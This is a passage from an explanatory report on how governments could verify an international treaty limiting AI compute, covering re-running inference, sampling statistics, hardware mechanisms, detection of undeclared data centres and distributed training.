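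Some of the six methods also share weaknesses, so they are not fully independent. Network taps and physical sensors both need trusted computers to analyse the data they collect. Whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence become weaker if a state confines the violation to a small, loyal group. Frontier AI projects involve many people, and Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But AI agents may reduce the number of people a project needs.

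However, the layers support one another. A state that wanted to corrupt the chips' security features would need help from designers, factory staff or technicians, any of whom might reveal the plan.

### One check from start to finish

Naci Cankaya's 2026 draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes how one check would work in a design for governments that don't trust each other's chips. He uses a single answer from an AI model as his example because inference is easier to check than training.

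1. A customer's question enters and the answer leaves through a cable that connects a group of chips to the outside world. A network tap on that cable copies everything that passes and computes hashes of it. Only the hashes go to the inspectors.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself and lists what each stretch of it contains. It can't rewrite the record afterwards, because a changed record would no longer match the hashes.
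3. The inspectors pick hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to load the original data, the model and its exact settings into a sealed computing room inside the data centre.
4. Computers in that room run the model on the same question and compare the result with the recorded answer. Other software checks whether the rules allow this model and this use.
5. The operator, the inspectors and a third party each have their own computers in the room. A verdict leaves only if all of them agree, and normally it contains little more than the hashes that passed.

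The operator fails the check if it can't supply the data or if the data doesn't match the hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so an investigation has to follow. An investigation also follows if the computers in the room produce different results.

Checking a training run would work similarly, except that the computers would start from one snapshot and repeat the work up to the next. The traffic is much harder to record. Baker and colleagues estimate that around 100 gigabytes a second flow between servers, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap there could store only random samples. Alternatively, inspectors could record only the traffic entering or leaving the entire training cluster.

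Re-running shows that the declared work took place, but it can't reveal work that the operator left out. Inspectors therefore also have to account for the chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest power meters on the servers, which show how many hours the chips were active. The inspectors then calculate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

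Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run that used all of them at 40 per cent of peak speed. If inspectors accept the 40 per cent figure, the declared run accounts for all the chip-hours. But if the operator actually reached 50 per cent, the declared run took only 17.3 million chip-hours, and the other 4.3 million could have been used for a secret run of about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is almost eight times a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but below a limit of 10^25.

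Inspectors could assume 50 per cent efficiency for everyone, but they would then suspect honest operators who are inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators reach the assumed efficiency. Inspectors could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern that the declared work should produce. The team admits that converting power readings into FLOP is difficult, since the conversion depends on the type of work, the temperature and the age of the chip.

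### What 300 checks can establish

The formula for sampling uranium containers, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, applies to training records too, with *f* as the fraction of false segments and *n* as the number that inspectors re-run. If 1 per cent are false, 300 checks give

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95,

or a chance of about 95 per cent of finding at least one. If only one segment in a thousand is false, the same 300 checks give 26 per cent, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95.

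Sampling is attractive because the number of checks needed to find a given fraction of a data centre's computation doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. But a training run of a given size is a smaller fraction of a larger data centre's computation, so finding it takes more checks. A company with a million H100s working at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP a year, and one per cent of that would be enough for 125 training runs of 10^24 FLOP. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a single run of that size, inspectors would have to re-run about 37,000 equal-sized segments of the year's computation. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, they would need to re-run only 36.

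All these figures hold only if the operator can't predict which segments the inspectors will choose, the record covers all the chips' work, and a false segment always fails when someone re-runs it. The last condition is doubtful, because an operator might invent a record that reproduces correctly even though the declared run never took place. Baker and colleagues discuss extra tests to detect such records, such as requiring starting weights and a training data order that inspectors can confirm are random. Choi and colleagues found experimental support for some of these tests in 2023, but nobody has shown which combination would be enough. Random ordering is also impossible in some reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, because the model generates the data during training.

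Honest segments must also pass. If one in a thousand fails for technical reasons, an innocent operator has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so a re-run may not match exactly. Cankaya has shown with a small model, Qwen3 4B, that inspectors can reproduce inference exactly if the operator records a few details, such as how many requests the chips processed together. A commenter on his draft accepted this for inference but expected training to be much harder, because the software, the data pipeline and the communication between chips would all have to behave identically. Cankaya suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready.

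Re-running a segment takes as much compute as running it the first time. If the operator of 10,000 H100s saved a snapshot every ten minutes for 90 days, there would be 12,960 segments, and checking 300 of them would repeat 2.3 per cent of the work. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need three weeks to do this at the same efficiency. With a snapshot every two hours, there would be only 1,080 segments, and checking 300 of them would repeat more than a quarter of the run.

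A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for trusted computers. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the confidential inputs. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Cankaya calculates that 100 of these chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's inference broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, each proof would take about ten times as long. Shavit considered the technique too inefficient for large training runs. It also doesn't yet handle the chips' rounding errors exactly.

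### Which methods are ready

Governments in a hurry could use simpler methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. Scher later led the work on the draft treaty. The post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines which measures governments could put in place securely with a year's notice. The table combines these two sources with the estimates of Ansari, Cankaya, and Baker and colleagues.

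| Method | Readiness | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Ready now | Stops all lawful work |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Ready now | Labour, and access to secret sites |
| Limits on bandwidth between machines | Within about a year | Stops most lawful training on those chips |
| Off-chip taps and sensors | Components exist, but nobody has tested a complete system | Up to one device per chip |
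| Secure enclaves | On sale, but not secure enough against a state | Replacing chips that have flaws |
| On-chip meters and logs | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread | New chips |
| Offline licences | Still need research and development | Gives the issuer power over other countries' chips |

Inspectors and cameras can make sure that declared chips stay where they are and that nobody tampers with the other equipment, but they can't see what a chip is computing unless the operator also lets them examine its code. Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off as a fallback for data centres that inspectors can't otherwise check. A power meter is enough to confirm that the chips are off, but the owner of 10,000 H100s would have about $310 million worth of hardware sitting idle.

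Limits on bandwidth would hinder training far more than inference, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model mostly receives and sends text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, a server rack with 100 H100-equivalents would handle about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second. The post suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. Fast cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, four million times as much. At the limit, the 10 gigabytes that machines might exchange in one training step would take more than a day to send.

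*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns, however, that developers might adapt their methods and that limits on communication alone might barely slow reinforcement learning.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and keeps the data secret even from the chip's owner. It can also sign a statement about what it ran. Nvidia's H100 has one, but Ansari notes that the current technology doesn't cover work spread over several chips, which rules out a frontier training run. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in its own and AMD's enclave technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair flaws in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

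On-chip meters would count the FLOP a chip performs. The H100 already has suitable counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and their readings pass through firmware that an owner might alter. A chip with an offline licence would need a new signed authorisation from time to time. Without one, it would slow down, in one design to 1 per cent of its normal speed. The licence would restrict the chip's use but not show what it computes. Offline licensing is the most politically sensitive of these hardware-enabled mechanisms, because whoever issues the licences could disable another country's chips. Several governments could share that power. Baker and colleagues also describe a version in which the government of the country that has the chips grants the licences, and inspectors can see only that it has done so.

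Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Some fall into more than one category, depending on the version. Those deployable now include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and export controls. Of the six mechanisms for verifying claims, only physical inspection is deployable now. On-chip metering, re-runnable training records and hardware off-switches all need more research, although a treaty would benefit most from them. Ansari estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Governments that started now would therefore get on-chip verification between 2032 and the end of 2034.

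### What researchers have built

Cankaya wants a much faster option, a system that can be installed on existing chips within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 H100s, that means less than $31 million, and ideally less than about $3 million. No complete system exists yet to show whether these goals are achievable.

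Several of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and researchers at Rice University have built a high-speed device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) combines these ideas in a schematic design for a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing taps for the fastest optical cables and has begun experimenting with wiping chips' memory. Nobody has yet built the simple, hard-wired version of the gateway that Cankaya considers necessary against a hostile state.

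*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three standards for inspections that would substantially slow training with today's algorithms. Inspectors could account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' work, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-run outputs exactly enough to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic unexplained. The author expects any one of these to delay violators by at least a year. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the standards, and existing re-running methods left about 1 per cent of the traffic unexplained. In a later, more hopeful note, the author expected researchers to build prototypes of some of these measures within months.

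An earlier forecast gives reason for caution. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" in less than two years. The guarantee is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, monitors its work and can be added to existing hardware. In April 2026, Ansari still listed it among the approaches without working prototypes. Lack of money may explain much of the delay. Baker and colleagues report that the idea received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that hardware-enabled mechanisms in general were expected to receive another $2 million to $10 million in 2025.

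The field is also very small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and non-profits. They mostly agreed on a minimum design, in which the operator declares its work and inspectors check it with devices outside the chips. Technical demonstrations were still at a very early stage. Participants found essentially no researchers in mainland China working on treaty verification, which could become a serious problem because the Chinese government would have to trust the equipment too.

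### Secrets, tampering and disguised training

A check involves the operator's secret weights, code and customer data. In Cankaya's design, none of this leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The operator receives a copy of every signal that the inspectors' devices send out and can confirm that it contains only hashes or an agreed verdict. A malicious device could still leak one bit of information by deliberately producing a fault, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

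Secrets are most at risk in the sealed room, because the inspectors' own computers handle them there. But the room might hold only three racks, so guards could watch it far more closely than a whole data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute has already run confidential tests in secure enclaves with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, though those partners trusted each other and rival governments would not.

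A state might also tamper with the equipment on its territory, perhaps with the help of the companies that made it. Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect, because a state laboratory can open and alter a single chip but can't realistically alter thousands. Inspectors would have a chance of detecting tampering by examining random samples, much as nuclear inspectors check their seals. Ansari is more worried about a weakness that a state plants during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip of that type.

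Cankaya doubts that rivals will ever trust the same complex chip. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by his account they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. His design therefore lets each government use its own computers and compares their results. Both sides need to trust only simple parts, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The design looks like the most promising answer to tampering by a state, though it still needs guards and repeated inspections, and nobody has tested it against a serious attacker.

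Training disguised as inference is harder to rule out. In one set of tests, software that analysed power use, network traffic and similar measurements recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operators weren't trying to mislead it. Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who were. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), a paper on checking declared work through the current a chip draws, cites a set of recordings from an Nvidia H200 that includes training hidden in declared inference.

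Re-running declared inference provides stronger evidence than recognising patterns, because the operator must show that its model produced the recorded answers. The value of this check depends on how much traffic and computing time it leaves unexplained. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, since the model spends much of its training time doing inference. A rule that covers only conventional training would therefore miss part of what inspectors need to check.

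Inspectors also need a way to respond to suspicious results. Commenters on Cankaya's draft expected many false alarms from the AI systems that would screen samples for forbidden uses. If inspectors got used to dismissing these alarms, a real violation could pass as another technical fault. Cankaya agrees that the two governments need a procedure for telling faults from cheating, but he has not yet designed one. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, from a request for clarification through a closer investigation to a temporary pause of the data centre. Such a procedure would keep one odd result from destroying the agreement, but a government could draw out every step to gain time.

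Another commenter predicted that heavy monitoring would push both lawful and forbidden work onto chips outside the system. Cheaper and less disruptive checks would reduce that pressure for lawful users, but not for those who intend to break the rules. Cankaya accepts that his design can't stop a government from building data centres inspectors don't know about.

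## Finding undeclared data centres

Even if inspectors account for every chip in declared data centres, they may know nothing about chips elsewhere. To find an undeclared site, they can look for a building that uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. They can also trace the chips, equipment and money that went into the site, and the people who worked on it. Governments already use most of these methods for other purposes, such as tracing dirty money and checking compliance with nuclear safeguards.

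### Satellite and aerial images

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre whose chips draw 10 megawatts has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat. Much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Picture quality is now seldom an obstacle. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, several companies offer images with a resolution of 25 centimetres or better, sharp enough to show people. Others photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres, and radar satellites work at night and through cloud.

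Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite pictures, regulatory filings and a model that infers power from visible cooling equipment. It puts Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite pictures of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies.

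The public already knew about these sites, though, and a site that nobody has mentioned is harder to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites and warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

Researchers disagree about how much inspectors can learn from a building's heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising, because the heat from a large computing site is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart think a state could fairly easily hide any differences between the cooling of an AI data centre and that of an ordinary one. Both views can be right, because heat shows that a building uses a lot of power, but many buildings without AI chips do too.

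Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building. They also need permission to enter a state's airspace, which a state hiding a large site would probably refuse. Satellites don't need permission, but Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement should still forbid interference with them, as the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons did.

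### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. A data centre's load is high and nearly flat, so it can stand out in a utility's records. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have used a similar check, comparing China's reported growth with its energy consumption to see whether the government was exaggerating it.

A utility can notice a flat load of 10 megawatts, but it can't tell from the load alone that the site is an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above that size. The estimate is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and some hospital and university campuses have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity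 of more than 10,000 megawatts.

Inspectors may learn more from how a site's power use varies from moment to moment than from the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of training in a data centre's power draw. The most effective method of evading it went undetected in about one run in seven after a day of monitoring, but needed 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. A violator with a fixed number of chips would therefore need almost twice as long. Such a detector could help inspectors tell an AI site from a smelter if they can get the readings. A utility in an unfriendly country won't supply them, and a determined state can keep a site's power use out of the ordinary records altogether.

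Power use is also becoming a poorer guide to compute. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for three years, a site using as much power as 10,000 H100s do today could do the work of about 41,000. Epoch AI projects a similar change in Omaha, where by the third quarter of 2028 Google will have 4.5 times as much compute but use only 1.7 times as much power. A hidden site could benefit only if it still received new chips, which is another reason to track chips.

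### Counting chips and following the money

Inspectors can also estimate how much hardware is missing before they know where it is. They add up the chips that factories have made, then subtract those that owners have declared and those that inspectors have seen destroyed. Any remainder is either hidden or the result of an error.

Worldwide, chip accounting gives only a rough upper limit on how many chips are hidden, and even 2 per cent of all AI chips would be enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 90 days. It works better for a single exporter or customer, because an auditor can count their few thousand chips one by one.

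Customs records help narrow the search to a region. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for regions that import far more chips than their declared data centres could use. They cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks exports of defence equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

A data centre also needs specialised power and cooling equipment, which Baker and colleagues suggest inspectors trace through suppliers' public statements and private paperwork. Building permits, news reports and social media posts can reveal undeclared construction. None of this proves much alone, but analysts can use it to list places to photograph.

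Banks may notice the purchase too. Buying 10,000 H100s costs $310 million, and few private buyers can spend that much without it showing up in financial records. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they now report suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Financial records are less useful against a government, which can pay for a covert project from a secret budget.

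### Intelligence and inspections

Spies, intercepted messages and defectors have exposed more secret weapons programmes than routine inspections have. These sources may matter even more for AI, because an intelligence agency doesn't need to recognise a data centre from outside if someone inside reveals its location. Small sites are again harder to find, since they employ fewer people who could expose them.

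Intercepted internet traffic probably won't reveal much, because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the heavy traffic between chips during training stays on the site's internal network. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals can help even with an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. That makes them useful for confirming a suspicion, but not for searching a whole country.

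In most cases, inspectors eventually have to go inside the building. Baker and colleagues propose inspecting suspected undeclared sites and checking that declared data centres have no hidden rooms with more chips. Iraq did secret nuclear work next door to inspected buildings, which shows why inspectors should also look around the site.

### The limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site can be before these methods fail. Their main clue is the cooling equipment, because it changes with the size of the site.

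| Site (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Data centres this size or larger worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

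A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small is suspicious. The equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hotel. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container and uses about as much power as a typical medium-sized business, of which the United States has millions.

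The direct evidence comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are very little evidence, because a classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Engineers say cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, which supports the 10-megawatt figure better than the classifier does.

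Searching a whole country for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI tried to catalogue only the largest and most visible sites, and those it identified hold about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Its ownership records cover 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips, but they don't always show which building the chips are in. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

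Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents on this evidence. The limit applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and the chance of detection falls sharply below it. For deliberately hidden sites they give a less certain range of 10,000 to 100,000, and they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

By one estimate, investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That sets an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a very loose one, because a million H100-equivalents in one place would need about 1,000 megawatts. This is more than four times what Google's chips in Omaha use, and a load that size would be extraordinarily hard to hide.

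Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information, and they stress that it isn't the smallest size anyone could detect. More work might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the effect of deliberate concealment the least understood part of the problem. They didn't examine how two rival governments would check each other's domestic searches.

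Even a rough estimate of the largest data centre that could go unnoticed should influence where a treaty sets its compute threshold. An unnoticed site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Searching for buildings therefore gives some assurance that nobody is secretly training at 10^27 FLOP, but very little that nobody is exceeding a limit of 10^24 or 10^25. To enforce those lower limits, governments would have to rely on chip tracking and informants.

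### False alarms and combined methods

A search can also fail by flagging too many innocent sites. Suppose governments screen 30,000 candidate sites, the high end of the estimate for data centres above 100 kilowatts, with a method that wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent ones. If nearly all the sites are innocent, governments would make about 1,500 needless inspections. If ten of the 30,000 were hidden AI data centres and the method found eight of them, only about one in 190 flagged sites would be a real violation.

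Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At that rate, 1,500 inspections would take 83 years. An AI treaty could allow many more, but each one would send foreign inspectors into a hospital, a factory or a military building. Satellites and power records are therefore more useful for choosing which sites to investigate further than for choosing where to send inspectors.

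Combining methods improves the odds. Suppose three methods each have a 40 per cent chance of finding a particular hidden site. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.4)^3 = 1 − 0.216 ≈ 0.78,

or 78 per cent. The assumption of independence does a lot of work here. If all three methods depended on the same clue, such as visible cooling equipment, a site without that clue would escape them all. In the worst case, the combined chance would be no better than 40 per cent.

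In a more realistic, intermediate case, half of all hidden sites might be well concealed, with each method finding 10 per cent of those and 70 per cent of the rest. Each method still finds 40 per cent overall, but three together find only 62 per cent of all hidden sites and 27 per cent of the well-concealed ones. Combining methods therefore helps least with the well-concealed sites, which inspectors most need to find.

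Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite pictures and power records as independent, because a data centre that looks like an ordinary building may still use an unusual amount of electricity. That is a good reason to use both, but both work less well on smaller sites, so they will tend to miss the same small ones. Purchase records and informants probably add more, since they don't depend on what a building looks like or how much power it uses.

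Using several methods also multiplies the false alarms, unless inspectors act only on sites that at least two methods flag. The table continues the example with three independent methods that each find 40 per cent of hidden sites and wrongly flag 5 per cent of 30,000 innocent ones.

| Inspectors visit a site if it is flagged by | Needless inspections | Chance of visiting a given hidden site |
|---|---|---|
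| At least one method | 4,280 | 78% |
| At least two methods | 220 | 35% |
| All three methods | 4 | 6% |

No row in the table is obviously the right choice. A government that thinks a single missed site could be fatal would accept thousands of needless visits, but its treaty partners might not. A sensible compromise is to start with checks that need few resources, such as taking new pictures or requesting an explanation, and to inspect only the sites that remain suspicious.

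### How much hardware could stay hidden

Aaron Scher guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty. He thought some owners might hide chips before the agreement began or pool hardware not made for AI, although he considered such pooling easy to detect. The table shows how long a training run would take if all the hidden chips worked as one cluster at 40 per cent of peak speed.

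| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |

At the low end of Scher's guessed range, a covert project could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in nine days, but it could not complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in any useful time. At the high end, it could exceed every proposed limit and would have more compute than two sites the size of Google's in Omaha, making it a serious competitor.

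However, Scher's figure covers all the hidden chips, which would probably be spread across different owners and locations. A single project might control only a fraction of them and would need some of those for experiments, so its largest training run would take longer than the table suggests.

Scher expects the stock of hidden chips to shrink as they wear out, but he knows of no good estimate of how fast this happens. Better algorithms counteract this loss by letting the remaining chips do more. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail every year to keep the danger constant.

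The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made a more detailed estimate for its scenario, AI 2040's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The estimate, quoted by commenters on *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the plan competently. The group is 80 per cent confident that China could have hidden between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute by the time the deal begins. Of today's 20.2 million chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000, which is within Scher's range.

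In absolute terms, the group's median is much higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its scenario assumes the world will have far more chips by then, about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The median also doesn't allow for the chance that investigators find the project later. It is mildly reassuring that the two ranges agree, but both are judgements by people who want a treaty, and nobody has tested either.

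Supporters of Plan A also argue that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. The remaining 1 per cent would be some 200,000 chips today, most of which presumably belong to universities and small firms with nothing to hide. If these owners declared their chips, the hidden ones would be easier to find.

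China is the hardest case. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, which is already above the top of Scher's range. A Chinese government that wanted a treaty to work could get most of these chips declared, since their owners broke American law, not Chinese law. If it wanted a covert project instead, it could use chips that foreign governments have never been able to count.

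The danger posed by a hidden stock of chips also depends on whether lawful developers keep advancing, as they would under Plan A but not under MIRI's halt. Plan A favours advancing through compute rather than new algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, could leak to a covert project.

### Training spread over many small sites

The discussion so far assumes that a large training run needs a large data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a simulation study for MIRI, found that a project could exceed current compute thresholds by spreading its training over many small sites, at extra cost.

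Ansari cites Milton Mueller, who argues against compute governance on the grounds that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Mueller calls such control unrealistic at best. Ansari considers this argument the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. But it is still unclear whether training spread across sites that communicate little can keep up with frontier training. Mueller's argument is also weaker while advanced training depends on chips that only a few factories can make.

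Rahman rated how well six countermeasures would work against private groups and against states. The last column shows the burden each would place on people who are doing nothing wrong.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for informants | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
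| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. None is higher than medium against a state, because a state can control its own records, borders and employees.

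Requiring owners to register clusters by memory would close a gap in the existing rules, which define a reportable cluster only by how fast it computes. A model also has to fit into the chips' memory, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman therefore proposes changing MIRI's draft treaty so that owners must register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it is slower than 16 H100s. In the simulation, this forced a violator to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality and raised the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about half. Ordinary research workstations and single AI servers would stay below the limit.

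A registry that records every chip's owner and location works about as well whether a thousand missing chips are in one building or fifty. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips for much the same reason. They add that more than 80 per cent of the power in data centres goes to work other than AI, so a search for buildings would lead inspectors to many sites with no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. They still recommend monitoring data centre construction.

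Spreading a project across more sites also exposes it to more potential informants, because people have to buy, install and repair the hardware at each one. The US Senate has approved rewards for reporting chip smuggling, and Rahman would extend them to reports of illegal training. Such a scheme needs no new hardware, so it could begin at once, but it would have trouble reaching people who work for a foreign government's secret project.

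Short-notice inspections could exploit the same weakness, because evidence from one site may expose the rest. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, since closing one might not stop the training. Rahman cites the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent, but this is only partly apt because those inspectors visited bases that the other side had declared. A closer precedent is the right of challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has long gone unused.

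All these measures get harder to justify as the sites they need to find get smaller. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments may have to monitor fairly small data centres, and warn that privacy would become a serious problem if consumer graphics cards became useful for large training runs. If the rules covered gaming computers, inspectors would have to enter people's homes, which is more intrusive than visiting a few hundred industrial sites under a system like nuclear safeguards.

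## Monitoring research and the people who do it

Chip controls limit how much compute a rogue project has, but better algorithms can reduce how much it needs. If algorithms keep improving, a dangerous capability will eventually require only a cluster too small for inspectors to find. Some proposals would therefore restrict AI research as well as hardware. Restricting research would be unnecessary if researchers needed large numbers of chips to find better algorithms, because chip controls would then stop the research too.

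### How much hardware new algorithms need

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used to pre-train two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original publications to estimate the total FLOP and hardware speed of the experiments behind each innovation. Half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, about 10^21 FLOP. A limit of eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, though researchers tested some of them on large clusters.

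The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A member of the MIRI Technical Governance Team noted that hardware of that speed would have been enough for about two-thirds of the innovations Barnett studied, so the treaty's chip controls would have blocked only about a third. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. A Llama model that performed no better took 30.8 million on faster chips, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

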